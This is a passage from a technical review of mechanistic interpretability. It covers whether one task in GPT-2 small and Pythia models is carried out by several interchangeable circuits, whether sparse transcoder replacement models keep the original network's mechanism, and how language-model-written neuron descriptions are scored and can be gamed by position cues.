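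Chen and colleagues then repeated the search 20 times. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits, which they take as evidence against a common core. But the circuits contained less than 3% of the model's connections on average. If the circuits had been unrelated, we would expect no connection to appear in all 20. The 11 shared connections were also more than 90% accurate by themselves, so a small part of the wiring seems to matter to every circuit.

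### Three connections that seem essential

Three of those 11 connections gave the right answer 86.7% of the time with everything else set to zero. They form a chain from the input to the first MLP layer, then to an attention head in layer 10, then to the output. Removing the chain from the circuits found earlier lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%. When Chen and colleagues barred the search from using these connections, it found no circuit with accuracy above 80%.

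They nevertheless argue that the chain isn't essential. When they split the prompts by the order of the names, the search found accurate circuits for each half that used none of the three connections.

However, each half is an easier task than the whole. In one half the answer is always the first name in the sentence, and in the other it is always the second. A circuit for one half could therefore rely on position and never detect which name is repeated. The result doesn't show that a circuit for the whole task can work without the chain.

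They also removed the three connections from the otherwise intact model:

| Connections removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The model can do without any single connection because the rest of it can compensate. It is less clear why removing two does so much damage. If the two connections are links in a chain, removing one should already break it, and removing the other should add little. Other parts of the model must be involved, but these figures aren't enough to identify them.

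### How different combinations add up to the same answer

Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why a network might have many circuits for one task. It treats a circuit as a set of contributions that add up to the output. Suppose six connections add the following amounts to the correct answer's lead:

1.3, 0.7, 1.6, 0.4, 1.1, 0.9

The first two add up to 2.0, and so do the middle two and the last two, so three pairs that share no members have the same effect.

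With enough connections, some sets of them will inevitably make nearly the same total contribution by coincidence. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 connections from 20. If each connection contributes between −1 and 1, the total for 10 lies between −10 and 10. Rounded to the nearest 0.01, that total can take only 2,001 values, so at least 93 of the choices must share a value.

The general condition compares the number of possible circuits with the number of distinguishable results:

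C(E, s) > (⌈2sB / δ⌉ + 1)^D

Here C(E, s) is the number of ways to choose s connections from E, B is the largest contribution a connection can make, and δ is the tolerance. D is the number of outputs to match (prompts times scores per prompt). If the condition holds, at least two circuits agree to within δ on every output. A stronger condition guarantees such a pair with little overlap.

Small differences in the scores don't change which answer ranks first if the top answer's lead is large enough. If the correct answer leads by 3 points and no score changes by as much as 1.5, it stays in the lead.

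One limit of the argument is that the number of distinguishable results grows very fast as prompts are added. With two prompts in the example above, there are about 4 million combinations of totals, far more than the 184,756 choices, so the guarantee no longer holds. The proof counts one connection per attention head or MLP layer, which gives only 156 for GPT-2 small. With 2,001 possible totals per prompt, 15 prompts are enough for the combinations of totals to outnumber the subsets of those 156 connections. The experiments divide the model into many more connections, so the same argument would cover more prompts there.

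Second, the theorem assumes that contributions add up. This is an approximation for networks close to the intact one, but the experiments set about 96% of the connections to zero.

Third, the counting argument shows only that two circuits agree with each other. Both could still differ from the full model, so the theorem separately assumes that each stays close to it. The theorem makes it plausible that many circuits exist, but the evidence that GPT-2 small has them comes from the experiments.

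### Different circuits that do the same work

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) made similar observations but reached a different conclusion. They studied a copying task in which a model reads five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and should continue with the sixth.

The study sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training text, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. It used ACDC, a method that prunes connections, to extract three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

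The circuits seemed to depend only slightly on word frequency. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band had an average overlap of 38.5%, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. Running the method again on new examples from the same band changed the circuit almost as much as switching bands.

The circuits also worked on words from other bands. In the four larger models, average accuracy ranged from 88% to 96% on a circuit's own band and from 86% to 95% on the others.

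Makou and colleagues then looked for a shared core. In the largest model, the strict core, made up of connections present in all five conditions, recovered only 14% of the circuits' accuracy. Connections present in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The strict core also contained most of the heads known for copying repeated text, including every induction head in the 1-billion-parameter model. In a smaller study of subject-verb agreement, a core shared by most conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

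**In the largest model, circuits from rarer bands worked better on common bands than the reverse, which the averages don't show.** Circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for rare words keep more connections. Even so, the gap means the circuits are not completely interchangeable.

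In another test, they added a band's specific connections to the strict core, and accuracy on other bands rose by 81% to 97% as much as on the original band. But the rise on the original band equals the entire gap between the core and the full circuit, even though the paper reports elsewhere that connections found in only one band contribute almost nothing. The added connections may therefore have included some that several bands share, which we would expect to help on other bands.

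### How a coarse test hides the differences

Many circuit studies test whole components rather than individual connections. If a head sends its output to 40 later components and the circuit includes only one of those connections, the test keeps the other 39 as well.

Makou and colleagues compared this coarse test with a finer one that keeps only the chosen connections. For the strict core of the largest model, accuracy was about 97% on the coarse test and about 12% on the finer one, a difference of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points.

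The coarse test can make an incomplete circuit look complete. It can also make two circuits look like one, because circuits with very different wiring may use many of the same components, as A and B do.

### Can the tests detect two mechanisms?

A test is not very informative if it always finds that circuits do the same work. Makou and colleagues therefore built a task with two known rules. Given one cue, a small network has to copy a word from the prompt, and given another, it has to ignore the prompt and answer from a table it memorized in training.

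Of the ten networks trained, seven learned both rules. In six of those, removing attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not the memorized answers, while removing MLPs in the same layers did the opposite. These six networks therefore used different parts for the two rules.

The circuit tests detected the difference in all six:

| Circuits compared | Average overlap | Do they transfer? |
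|---|---|---|
| Same rule, different extractions | 78.9% | Almost perfectly |
| Different rules | 21.1% | Connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other |

This control makes it unlikely that the main tests would have missed completely different mechanisms for rare and common words, but it doesn't show that the tests can detect two copies of one rule.

A search like ACDC can keep either of two equivalent heads and discard the other. If two searches kept different copying heads, both circuits would work on every band, and the transfer test would correctly show that they do the same job, but not that the model has two copies. Makou and colleagues suggest redundant pathways as a reason repeated searches select different connections. Their results are therefore evidence against separate mechanisms for rare and common words, but not against hidden duplication.

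Their interchange interventions have a similar limit. They copied the running sum at the last word from one run into another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two runs were on the same band. But these figures come from the layer where the swap worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models and a late one in the other two. By then the sum probably already contains the answer, so the swap would work even if two separate mechanisms had computed it.

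### Does the second circuit run while the first is working?

The case for several mechanisms has a different weakness. Circuits A and B in GPT-2 small share only 96 connections, so removing A leaves 93% of B's connections (1,193 of 1,289) and most of the rest of the model in place. If B were an independent copy, the model should still choose the right name, but the model's accuracy falls to 46.2%. By contrast, when the name mover heads are removed, backup heads preserve most of the correct name's lead.

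The search favours this outcome because its incompleteness term penalizes any circuit that the model can perform the task without. If a model had two complete and independent copies of a circuit, it could still perform the task with either one removed, so both would be penalized. The search is therefore biased against finding the clearest kind of hidden duplication.

Chen and colleagues say that both circuits are active when the model runs normally, but they measured each circuit's accuracy with everything else set to zero. Neither study tests whether B helps to produce the answer in the intact network or works only when the rest of the network is set to zero.

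The fall to 46.2% has several possible explanations. One is that the connections A shares with B matter most. Removing A also removes these 96 connections, which probably include some or all of the three-connection chain.

Another possibility is that B is active in the intact model but too weak to overcome the parts that oppose it. Suppose A and B each add 2 points to the correct name's lead and the rest of the model subtracts 3:

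| What runs | Lead of the correct name |
|---|---|
| Everything | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 |
| A alone | 2 |
| B alone | 2 |
| Everything except A | 2 − 3 = −1 |

If circuits A and B each give the right answer alone, but the model gives a wrong answer when either one is removed, then B contributes to the answer but cannot replace A. Two groups of neurons that can each flip an answer may also be separate contributors rather than copies.

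B may also compute something in isolation that it never computes in the intact model, because setting everything else to zero changes the inputs to its components.

The three-connection chain may be an example. It ends in one of the "negative name movers" that Wang and colleagues identified, heads that normally lower the correct name's score. The chain gives this head words to read but no information about where to attend, so the head probably attends to all the words about equally. Because the wrong name appears twice in the prompt and the correct name once, a head that lowers the score of every name it reads would lower the wrong name's score more, leaving the correct name ahead. If this explanation is right, the chain succeeds by using the head in a way the intact model does not.

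Some fairly simple experiments could separate these possibilities. Researchers could remove only the 1,062 connections that are in A but not in B. They could also compare the values of B's components in the intact model with their values when B runs alone. If the values differ greatly, B's success in isolation is weak evidence of how the model normally works. If they are similar, researchers could swap them between prompts in the intact model to test whether they influence the answer.

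### How much of the disagreement comes from the methods?

The two studies differ in almost every choice that affects how much their circuits overlap:

| | Chen and colleagues | Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M | Five Pythia models, 70M to 1.4B |
| Main task | Choose between two names | Copy a word from earlier in the prompt |
| A correct answer | Beats one other name | Beats every other token |
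| Value of removed connections | Zero | Value from an altered prompt |
| Search | Penalizes overlap | Does not penalize overlap |
| Average or reported overlap | 4.1% for the main pair | 37% to 79%, depending on the model |

Two further experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that these choices matter. In the first, they ran ACDC on the name task several times, changing only the order in which it examined the heads in each layer. When they replaced removed connections with values from another prompt, the circuits averaged 353 connections, of which 174 (about half) appeared in every circuit. When they used zeros instead, the circuits averaged 2,195 connections, of which only 302 (about a seventh) appeared in every circuit.

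The second experiment used Edge Pruning. When the circuits only had to give the correct name a higher probability than the other name, the lowest overlap between any two was 6.4%. When they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap was 34.0%. The two-name test is easier, so more combinations of connections can pass it.

Stricter tests therefore remove much of the variety, but an overlap of 34.0% is still far below what a unique circuit would produce. Model size doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since the overlap in the copying task was lowest in the largest Pythia model.

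Makou and colleagues also tried setting removed connections to zero. In models with 410 million parameters or more, accuracy fell too low to show whether the circuits were equivalent. Researchers could make a more direct comparison by running the overlap-penalized search on the copying task, once with zeros and once with values from altered prompts, and then testing every circuit both alone and inside the intact model.

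### One true algorithm or a useful description?

These results also mean different things depending on what an explanation is for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes two views. On the realist view, a network runs one true algorithm, which researchers should try to discover. On the pragmatist view, an explanation is a model that helps people predict, change and control the network, and it is good enough if it answers their stated questions.

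When several circuits succeed, a realist can ask for stronger evidence. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to give a causal reason for each part it leaves out. Under that rule, anyone explaining GPT-2's choice of name with circuit A alone would have to give a causal reason for leaving out the rest of B.

A realist can also accept that the true mechanism is larger than any one circuit. If a network has two paths that each produce the answer, a single true description can include both. Finding two circuits is then a reason to extend the explanation rather than to doubt that a true one exists. Chen and colleagues lean towards a broader description, in which many partly redundant circuits together support a task.

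A pragmatist has less reason to worry about several circuits. Circuits A and B are equally good for predicting which name GPT-2 small will choose on prompts like those tested. Méloux and colleagues illustrate the pragmatic view with a dispute over an intervention method. Makelov and colleagues warned that the method could activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that the method's explanations still let people predict and control the model. The same reply could defend circuit B even if B were inactive in the intact network.

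An explanation that names an inactive circuit is hard to defend if someone wants to remove the behaviour, since deleting that circuit would change nothing. Someone who wants to know whether a second path would still work after the first is deleted has to include deleting each path separately, and both together, among the declared questions. Once those questions are included, a pragmatist also has to reject an explanation that leaves out a working copy of the circuit.

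Some disagreements may remain even after every practical test. Méloux and colleagues compare them to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. The comparison fits two readings of one neuron better than it fits two circuits, because an experimenter can remove circuit A and leave circuit B in place. Claims about which circuit the network needs therefore lead to different predictions.

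In *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, Srinivas proposes changing how people train networks. Training rewards the right outputs, so it leaves much of the internal structure arbitrary. For example, a developer can scramble a layer's values and undo the scrambling in the next layer without affecting any output. Srinivas suggests adding training constraints that favour a more predictable structure, but leaves open which constraints would work. The proposal could make future networks easier to explain, but it doesn't help people review a finished one.

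## Do sparse replacement models keep the original mechanism?

A sparse replacement model can closely reproduce a network's values while computing them in a different way. Researchers have built examples in which the replacement memorizes something the network did not, or skips a step the network carries out. In real language models, the best-supported parts of a replacement are often those that match single neurons in the original.

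### Describing a layer's values and imitating its computation

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second, wider layer whose units are mostly zero on any given token. Ideally, each of these units, called features, responds to something recognizable, such as mentions of Copenhagen.

A sparse autoencoder re-describes the values at one point in the network. It converts a list of activations x into feature values z, then rebuilds x from them. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) uses a version called TopK, which keeps only the k largest feature values:

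- z = TopK(W_enc × (x − b))
- x̂ = W_dec × z + b
- loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

The encoder weights W_enc determine what each feature responds to, the decoder weights W_dec determine what it adds to the result, and b is a constant.

A transcoder instead reads a layer's input and predicts the layer's output, as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains. With y for the true output and ŷ for the prediction:

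loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ × sparsity penalty

The penalty grows as features become more active, and λ sets its weight. TopK versions limit the number of active features directly, so they don't need the penalty.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that moving from describing a network's activations to imitating its computation introduced a new kind of error. If an autoencoder's features are readable and account for the activations, they are a valid description of what the activations contain. But a transcoder's features can be readable and accurate on the training data while producing the outputs by a different mechanism from the network's, which may fail on other inputs. Each transcoder has to match the network's values after a single layer, which limits how much the mechanisms can differ, just as two sorting programs that had to hold the same list after every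 step would probably be the same program.

This risk doesn't make autoencoders better than transcoders for studying computation. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested both on a network whose true components were known. The cosine similarity between the recovered output directions and the true ones averaged 0.709 for transcoders and 0.465 for autoencoders.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

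Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each feature reads the running sum at one layer and can write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ therefore adds up contributions from features at all layers k up to ℓ:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) × a(k)

Here a(k) stands for the feature values at layer k. Training minimizes the squared error over all layers plus this penalty:

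λ × Σ tanh(c × ‖Wᵢ‖ × aᵢ), summed over every feature i

‖Wᵢ‖ is the combined length of all of the feature's decoder weights, and c is a constant.

A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of every MLP layer. For the 18-layer model, the largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, and the original got them right with less than 80% confidence.

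To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention patterns and normalization divisors at the original model's values and add the transcoder's error at each layer back in as a constant. This guarantees that the replacement model's outputs on that prompt match the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models share a mechanism.

The attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The connection from feature s to feature t has the strength:

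A(s→t) = value of s × weight from s to t

If a "Texas" feature has the value 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it adds 2 to the total that determines whether "say Austin" becomes active. A pruning step then removes about 90% of the nodes.

Error nodes have no incoming connections, so the graph doesn't show what produced them. In one case, someone scrambled the letters in a request for malware, and Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what caused the refusal.

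Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features rather than errors. The completeness score counts partial explanations, while the replacement score counts only complete ones. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) changed one fact in a language model but kept the transcoder from before the edit. On prompts about that fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3 but the completeness score by only about 0.06, because the error terms made up for what the old transcoder could no longer reproduce.

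### Testing the graph on the original network

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that an attribution graph primarily explains the replacement model. The explanation applies to the original model only if the replacement is faithful. Researchers can test this by changing a feature and observing the effect on the original model. In one experiment, they suppressed a feature for Texas and put in one for California, and the original model answered "Sacramento". A replacement with the wrong mechanism would tend to predict effects that don't occur.

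Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded how later features changed. The rank correlation between the graphs' predictions and the measured effects was 0.72. When they made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore better evidence for a short chain of steps than for a long one.

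Some of these checks are easier to pass than they appear. With attention patterns fixed, a feature's direct effect on the next feature is almost certain to match the graph, so only the indirect effects test the graph. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues also usually changed several features at once and reported the range of layers with the largest effect. They often had to make features negative because setting them to zero had too little effect.

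### A transcoder that memorizes what the network did not

Olah's toy model shows how a replacement can acquire a mechanism that the original lacks. The original layer returns the absolute value of each input, using two ReLU units per input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Most inputs are zero, and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data finds the two units almost exactly. Olah then made one data point, p, appear repeatedly. Its first three values are 1 and the others are 0. With p making up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a new "datapoint feature":

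y += p × ReLU(λ × (p · x) − b)

Here λ is a scale and p · x is the sum of the first three inputs. If λ is 1 and b is 2, the feature is 3 − 2 = 1 on the repeated point and contributes p, which is the right answer. If only one of the three inputs is 1, the feature is zero.

Two conditions are necessary for a transcoder to memorize a point that the network itself has not memorized:

- The point must appear repeatedly in the transcoder's training data.
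- Training must favour sparse activity. The datapoint feature handles p with one active feature instead of three, which lowers the penalty.

In Olah's experiments, the amount of memorization depended on the product of the two, so strong sparsity pressure could make up for less repetition.

The mechanism is wrong even though the output for p is right. Suppose the second input falls from 1 to 0.9:

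| | First output | Second output | Third output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Datapoint feature | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the original, each output depends only on its own input. The datapoint feature makes all three outputs depend on all three inputs.

### Matching slopes as a remedy

The Jacobian of a layer is a table of slopes that gives the change in each output for a small change in each input. At p, the original's Jacobian has a 1 where an output meets its own input and 0 elsewhere for the first three inputs. The datapoint feature above has a 1 in all nine places. Olah therefore added a penalty for the difference between the two tables:

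‖J_network − J_transcoder‖²

Computing the full tables would take too much compute, so he multiplied both by random vectors and compared the results. With this penalty, the datapoint feature disappeared, but the features for the three inputs in p still differed a little from the correct ones.

The remedy has limits, because training can also reduce the penalty by creating features with large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active but have steep slopes. Matching the Jacobian exactly may also be undesirable. If a network spreads one concept over ten neurons that also represent other things, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one strong pattern for the concept and nine weak ones that aren't worth copying.

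Olah calls the note very preliminary and has low confidence in all its claims. Anyone can check the arithmetic of the datapoint feature, but the note doesn't show how often such features form in transcoders for language models.

### Copies that the replacement invents

Olah used a tanh penalty because, with the standard L1 penalty, transcoders with spare capacity essentially learned duplicate features. The arithmetic suggests why. L1 adds up the feature values, so splitting a feature into two copies costs nothing, while tanh levels off and makes a second copy expensive:

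| | L1 penalty | tanh penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One feature with value 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Two copies with value 2 each | 2 + 2 = 4 | 0.96 + 0.96 = 1.93 |

A graph built on such a transcoder could show two mechanisms where the network has one unit.

Large dictionaries can also split one job among many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and features seemed to become narrower as the transcoder grew. Each feature may respond to a different context in which "during" is likely. But the number of features depends partly on the size of the transcoder, so we can't use it to count the network's mechanisms for producing the word.

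### Copies and steps that the replacement merges

The opposite error occurs when one feature represents computation that takes place in several layers. Ameisen and colleagues prompted their 18-layer model with the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to". When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in layer 1.

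Merging them made the graph easier to read but hid a pattern in which Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other. Ameisen and colleagues say the cross-layer version is unfaithful if the original model does this too.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates a more serious case in a hand-built network. The network receives four inputs, each 1 or −1, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer has four neurons:

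- e = ReLU(a − b − 1) and f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1) and h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines them as ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1). If both pairs differ, the four values add up to 2 and the result is 1. Otherwise the result is 0.

With enough sparsity pressure, a cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer feature. Its eight working first-layer features acted as a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly. Separate transcoders for each layer were also perfectly accurate but kept the second step.

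The penalty favours the shortcut because it uses the combined length of a feature's decoder weights. A feature that writes with length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, while four separate features that each write to one layer with length 1 have a total length of 4. Penalizing each layer's weights separately would remove this advantage, but someone who tried a version of this on Qwen 3 reported that it made little difference to how feature activity was spread over the layers.

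The evidence from real models is less certain. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, the two methods gave different accounts of how the model recites the MIT software licence. The separate transcoders showed a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs helping to produce the word "sell". Weakening this feature changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer graph had no equivalent feature and suggested pure memorization. Nobody knows the true mechanism, so the cross-layer account could still be right.

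Researchers can test whether two layers work in parallel or in sequence by blocking what one passes to the other. Suppose layers 3 and 8 both write "Copenhagen". If layer 8 still writes it when it can't read layer 3's contribution, the two layers work independently, and a replacement model that represents both with a single feature hides the duplication. If layer 8 stops writing it, layer 8 depends on layer 3 and can't be a backup for it.

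*fmxcoders* studied crosscoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained on several layers together. Their features appeared to be spread evenly over the layers, but on average only one or two layers effectively determined whether a feature was active. How widely a feature writes across layers is therefore not enough to show whether a sparse replacement model keeps the original mechanism.

Hand-made groups can also hide separate computations. Ameisen and colleagues combine features with similar roles into "supernodes". One supernode contains three features that respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts, grouped because all three help the model write an acronym containing D. Suppressing the whole group shows that it matters, but not whether the three features are copies or make different contributions.

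The graph shows only active features by default, so it has no node for a duplicate feature that is inactive and serves as a backup. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for inactive features that would become active after a single ablation. Duplicated attention heads are harder to see because each connection between two features adds up all the paths through attention heads. Two heads that move the same name to the same position would therefore contribute to a single connection.

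### Readable features in random networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readable features show that a sparse autoencoder has found what the network learned. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and, as a null test, on versions of those models with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored how well the descriptions predicted which tokens would activate the features.

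In many settings, random and trained models had similar scores. The scores were near chance only in a control that gave every token a new random embedding each time it occurred. The difference between the two was clearer in the smallest models than in the largest.

In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random models, features at every depth responded to only one or a few. A feature that detects the word "cat", for example, is easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing about cats.

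Heap and colleagues note that the autoencoder may be faithfully describing the simple computation that a random network performs. The descriptions can therefore be correct, but a high readability score doesn't show that a feature is part of anything the network learned. They tested autoencoders, not transcoders. They recommend comparing results with random networks and measuring how abstract the features are.

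### Dictionaries that change between training runs

If a dictionary listed the network's true parts, retraining it should produce much the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Only 30% of features appeared in both runs. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK versions, so a penalty that can encourage duplicates may still give more repeatable results.

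The unstable features are not necessarily noise. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that features that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. The unstable features have little effect individually, but they reflect shared structure that each run divides up differently.

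Two graphs from different training runs may have different nodes and still describe the same mechanism. Before calling them rival explanations, a reviewer should check whether the two sets of features represent the same information.

### Tests on real language models

Several recent studies assess replacement models by their outputs. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found that the replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model chose the same token as the original 98.7% of the time. It concludes that poor decomposition cannot explain why it found no circuits for extracting information in that model. *DifFRACT* (2026) considers its transcoders faithful enough for circuit analysis because an image generator still produced qualitatively the same pictures after they replaced 32 of its layers. Neither conclusion follows from the outputs alone, since the replacement for the hand-built network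 above matched its outputs perfectly but left out a step.

Agreement rates also need a baseline. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trained transcoders to capture how a reasoning model differs from the base model it came from. With about ten active features per token, the resulting model disagreed with the reasoning model on 9.2% of tokens, but the base model without transcoders disagreed on only 39.2%.

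A stricter test mixes original and replaced layers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes three versions: replacing one layer at a time, replacing every layer but giving each one the original's values as input, and replacing every layer and letting each pass its errors to the next. A perfectly faithful copy would do about equally well on all three. In the reasoning-model study, leaving out one part of the training loss kept errors in the internal values low but made predictions much worse when original and replaced layers were combined.

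In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared features directly with the neurons they replace. They searched 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models for "neuron features", whose encoder and decoder weights both closely match those of one neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma models, these made up 5.9% to 37.1% of the dictionary but 57.9% to 82.8% of all feature activity.

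They then compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the original's in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. A similarity of 1 would mean the same pattern of slopes. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3, as did the neuron features alone, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. So most of the measurable agreement with the original came from features that resemble its own neurons.

The neuron features were also more likely to reappear when Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder twice on that layer:

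| Features in the dictionary | Found in both runs | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) |

Expanding the dictionary about thirtyfold only doubled the number of features that both runs found. The total came close to 20,480, which is the layer's neuron count when positive and negative activity are counted separately.

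These results don't show that the remaining features are useless. Transcoders often had a feature for a particular two-word phrase, while single neurons almost never did, though Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents such features. They also compared only slopes, not the effects of larger interventions. Olah's argument is another reason not to expect a perfect score.

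In a further experiment, each feature's encoder started close to a randomly chosen neuron's input weights instead of at random values. After training, 92% of features still had an encoder fairly similar to a neuron's input weights, compared with 11% after a random start, and the transcoder reached the same loss sooner. Two transcoders can therefore fit a layer equally well with very different features, so the training loss can't be used to tell which one better describes the mechanism.

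## Are explanations written in plain language faithful?

Explanations in plain language often contain real information about a model, but they can leave out something that determined its output, and many tests would miss the omission. Language models now write such explanations on a large scale, both for their own answers and for neurons, circuits and the features of sparse replacement models.

### How a description of a neuron gets its score

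In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe neurons in a smaller language model. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) explains the procedure. GPT-4 read five 64-token excerpts on which a neuron was most active and described what the neuron responds to. Then, in a step called simulation, GPT-4 used only that description to predict how active the neuron would be on new text.

The score is the correlation between the predictions and the true activations. With a for the true activation of each token, p for the predicted one, and ā and p̄ for their averages:

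score = Σ (a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ (a − ā)² × Σ (p − p̄)²)

Suppose a neuron responds strongly to days of the week and weakly to medical jobs, but its description is "days of the week":

| Tokens | True activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| "Monday", "Friday" | 10 | 10 |
| "doctor", "nurse" | 3 | 0 |
| Six other words | 0 | 0 |

The score is 148 / √(150.4 × 160) ≈ 0.95, although the description leaves out half of the words that activate the neuron. The correlation depends mostly on strong activations, so missing the weak ones lowers the score only slightly.

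If the neuron responded just as strongly to medical jobs, the score would fall to 0.61. But if the test text contained no medical jobs, the score would be a perfect 1. The describer can also miss the second role if the excerpts it sees don't show it. If 80% of a neuron's strongest excerpts mention days of the week, five excerpts drawn at random will all mention them about 33% of the time. OpenAI acknowledged that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and that its descriptions captured correlations rather than mechanisms.

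Detection and fuzzing are simpler tests. In detection, a language model reads an excerpt and decides whether it fits the description. In fuzzing, it decides whether marked tokens in the excerpt fit the description. According to *Semantic Regexes* (2025), these two tests penalize descriptions that are too narrow. In a third test, a language model writes new examples from the description, and the tester checks whether they activate the feature. This test penalizes descriptions that are too broad. A description that does well on only one type of test may therefore be too narrow or too broad.

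### High scores without reading the description

The test examples can also reveal the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing results for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes feature descriptions. The excerpts were 17 tokens long, and the most active token was in the centre in 91.3% of those that activated the feature.

Chen tried a rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating excerpts, was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the software had instead marked random tokens in the non-activating excerpts, the rule would have scored 0.880, and its lead would not have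 been statistically clear.

OpenAI's simulation data had a similar problem, because each neuron's most activating excerpts came first. A rule that predicted activity on the first five excerpts scored 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. Chen chose this rule after looking at the data, which may have inflated its score.

The language models don't seem to have relied on the centre mark, since they rarely followed it on the few examples where it pointed to the wrong answer (16 for each model). But a score of 0.838 means little if a rule that ignores the text scores higher.

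Chen cut ordinary text at random positions, so that the strongest token could be anywhere, and ran a simulation with one commercial model. The average correlation was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, which served as a baseline. The descriptions therefore contain information about when features are active, though much less than a perfect score would require.

### Testing what a component does

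Two neurons could both respond to days of the week, while one makes "morning" a more likely next word and the other makes it less likely. They would get the same description and the same simulation score. Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that a description can score well in simulation and still miss a neuron's causal role.

A stricter test changes the component. In the version that *Semantic Regexes* uses, the model continues random text twice, once with the feature amplified and once with it ablated, and a second language model judges whether the description fits the results. Suppose the description is "days of the week", and 12 of 20 continuations mention a day when the feature is amplified but only 2 of 20 when it is ablated. Unlike a simulation score, this difference is evidence that the feature makes the model write about days.

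A feature can fail this test even if its description is partly right. For example, if a feature activates on mentions of days and promotes the word "morning", amplifying it won't produce more mentions of days. A good description should state separately what activates the feature and what the feature does.

Backup components can also distort the results of ablation tests. If someone ablated GPT-2 small's name movers, their backups would preserve most of the behaviour, so an accurate description of the name movers would seem wrong. Amplifying a component avoids this problem, although an unnaturally large value may have effects that never occur in normal use.

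### Do models mention the hints that changed their answers?

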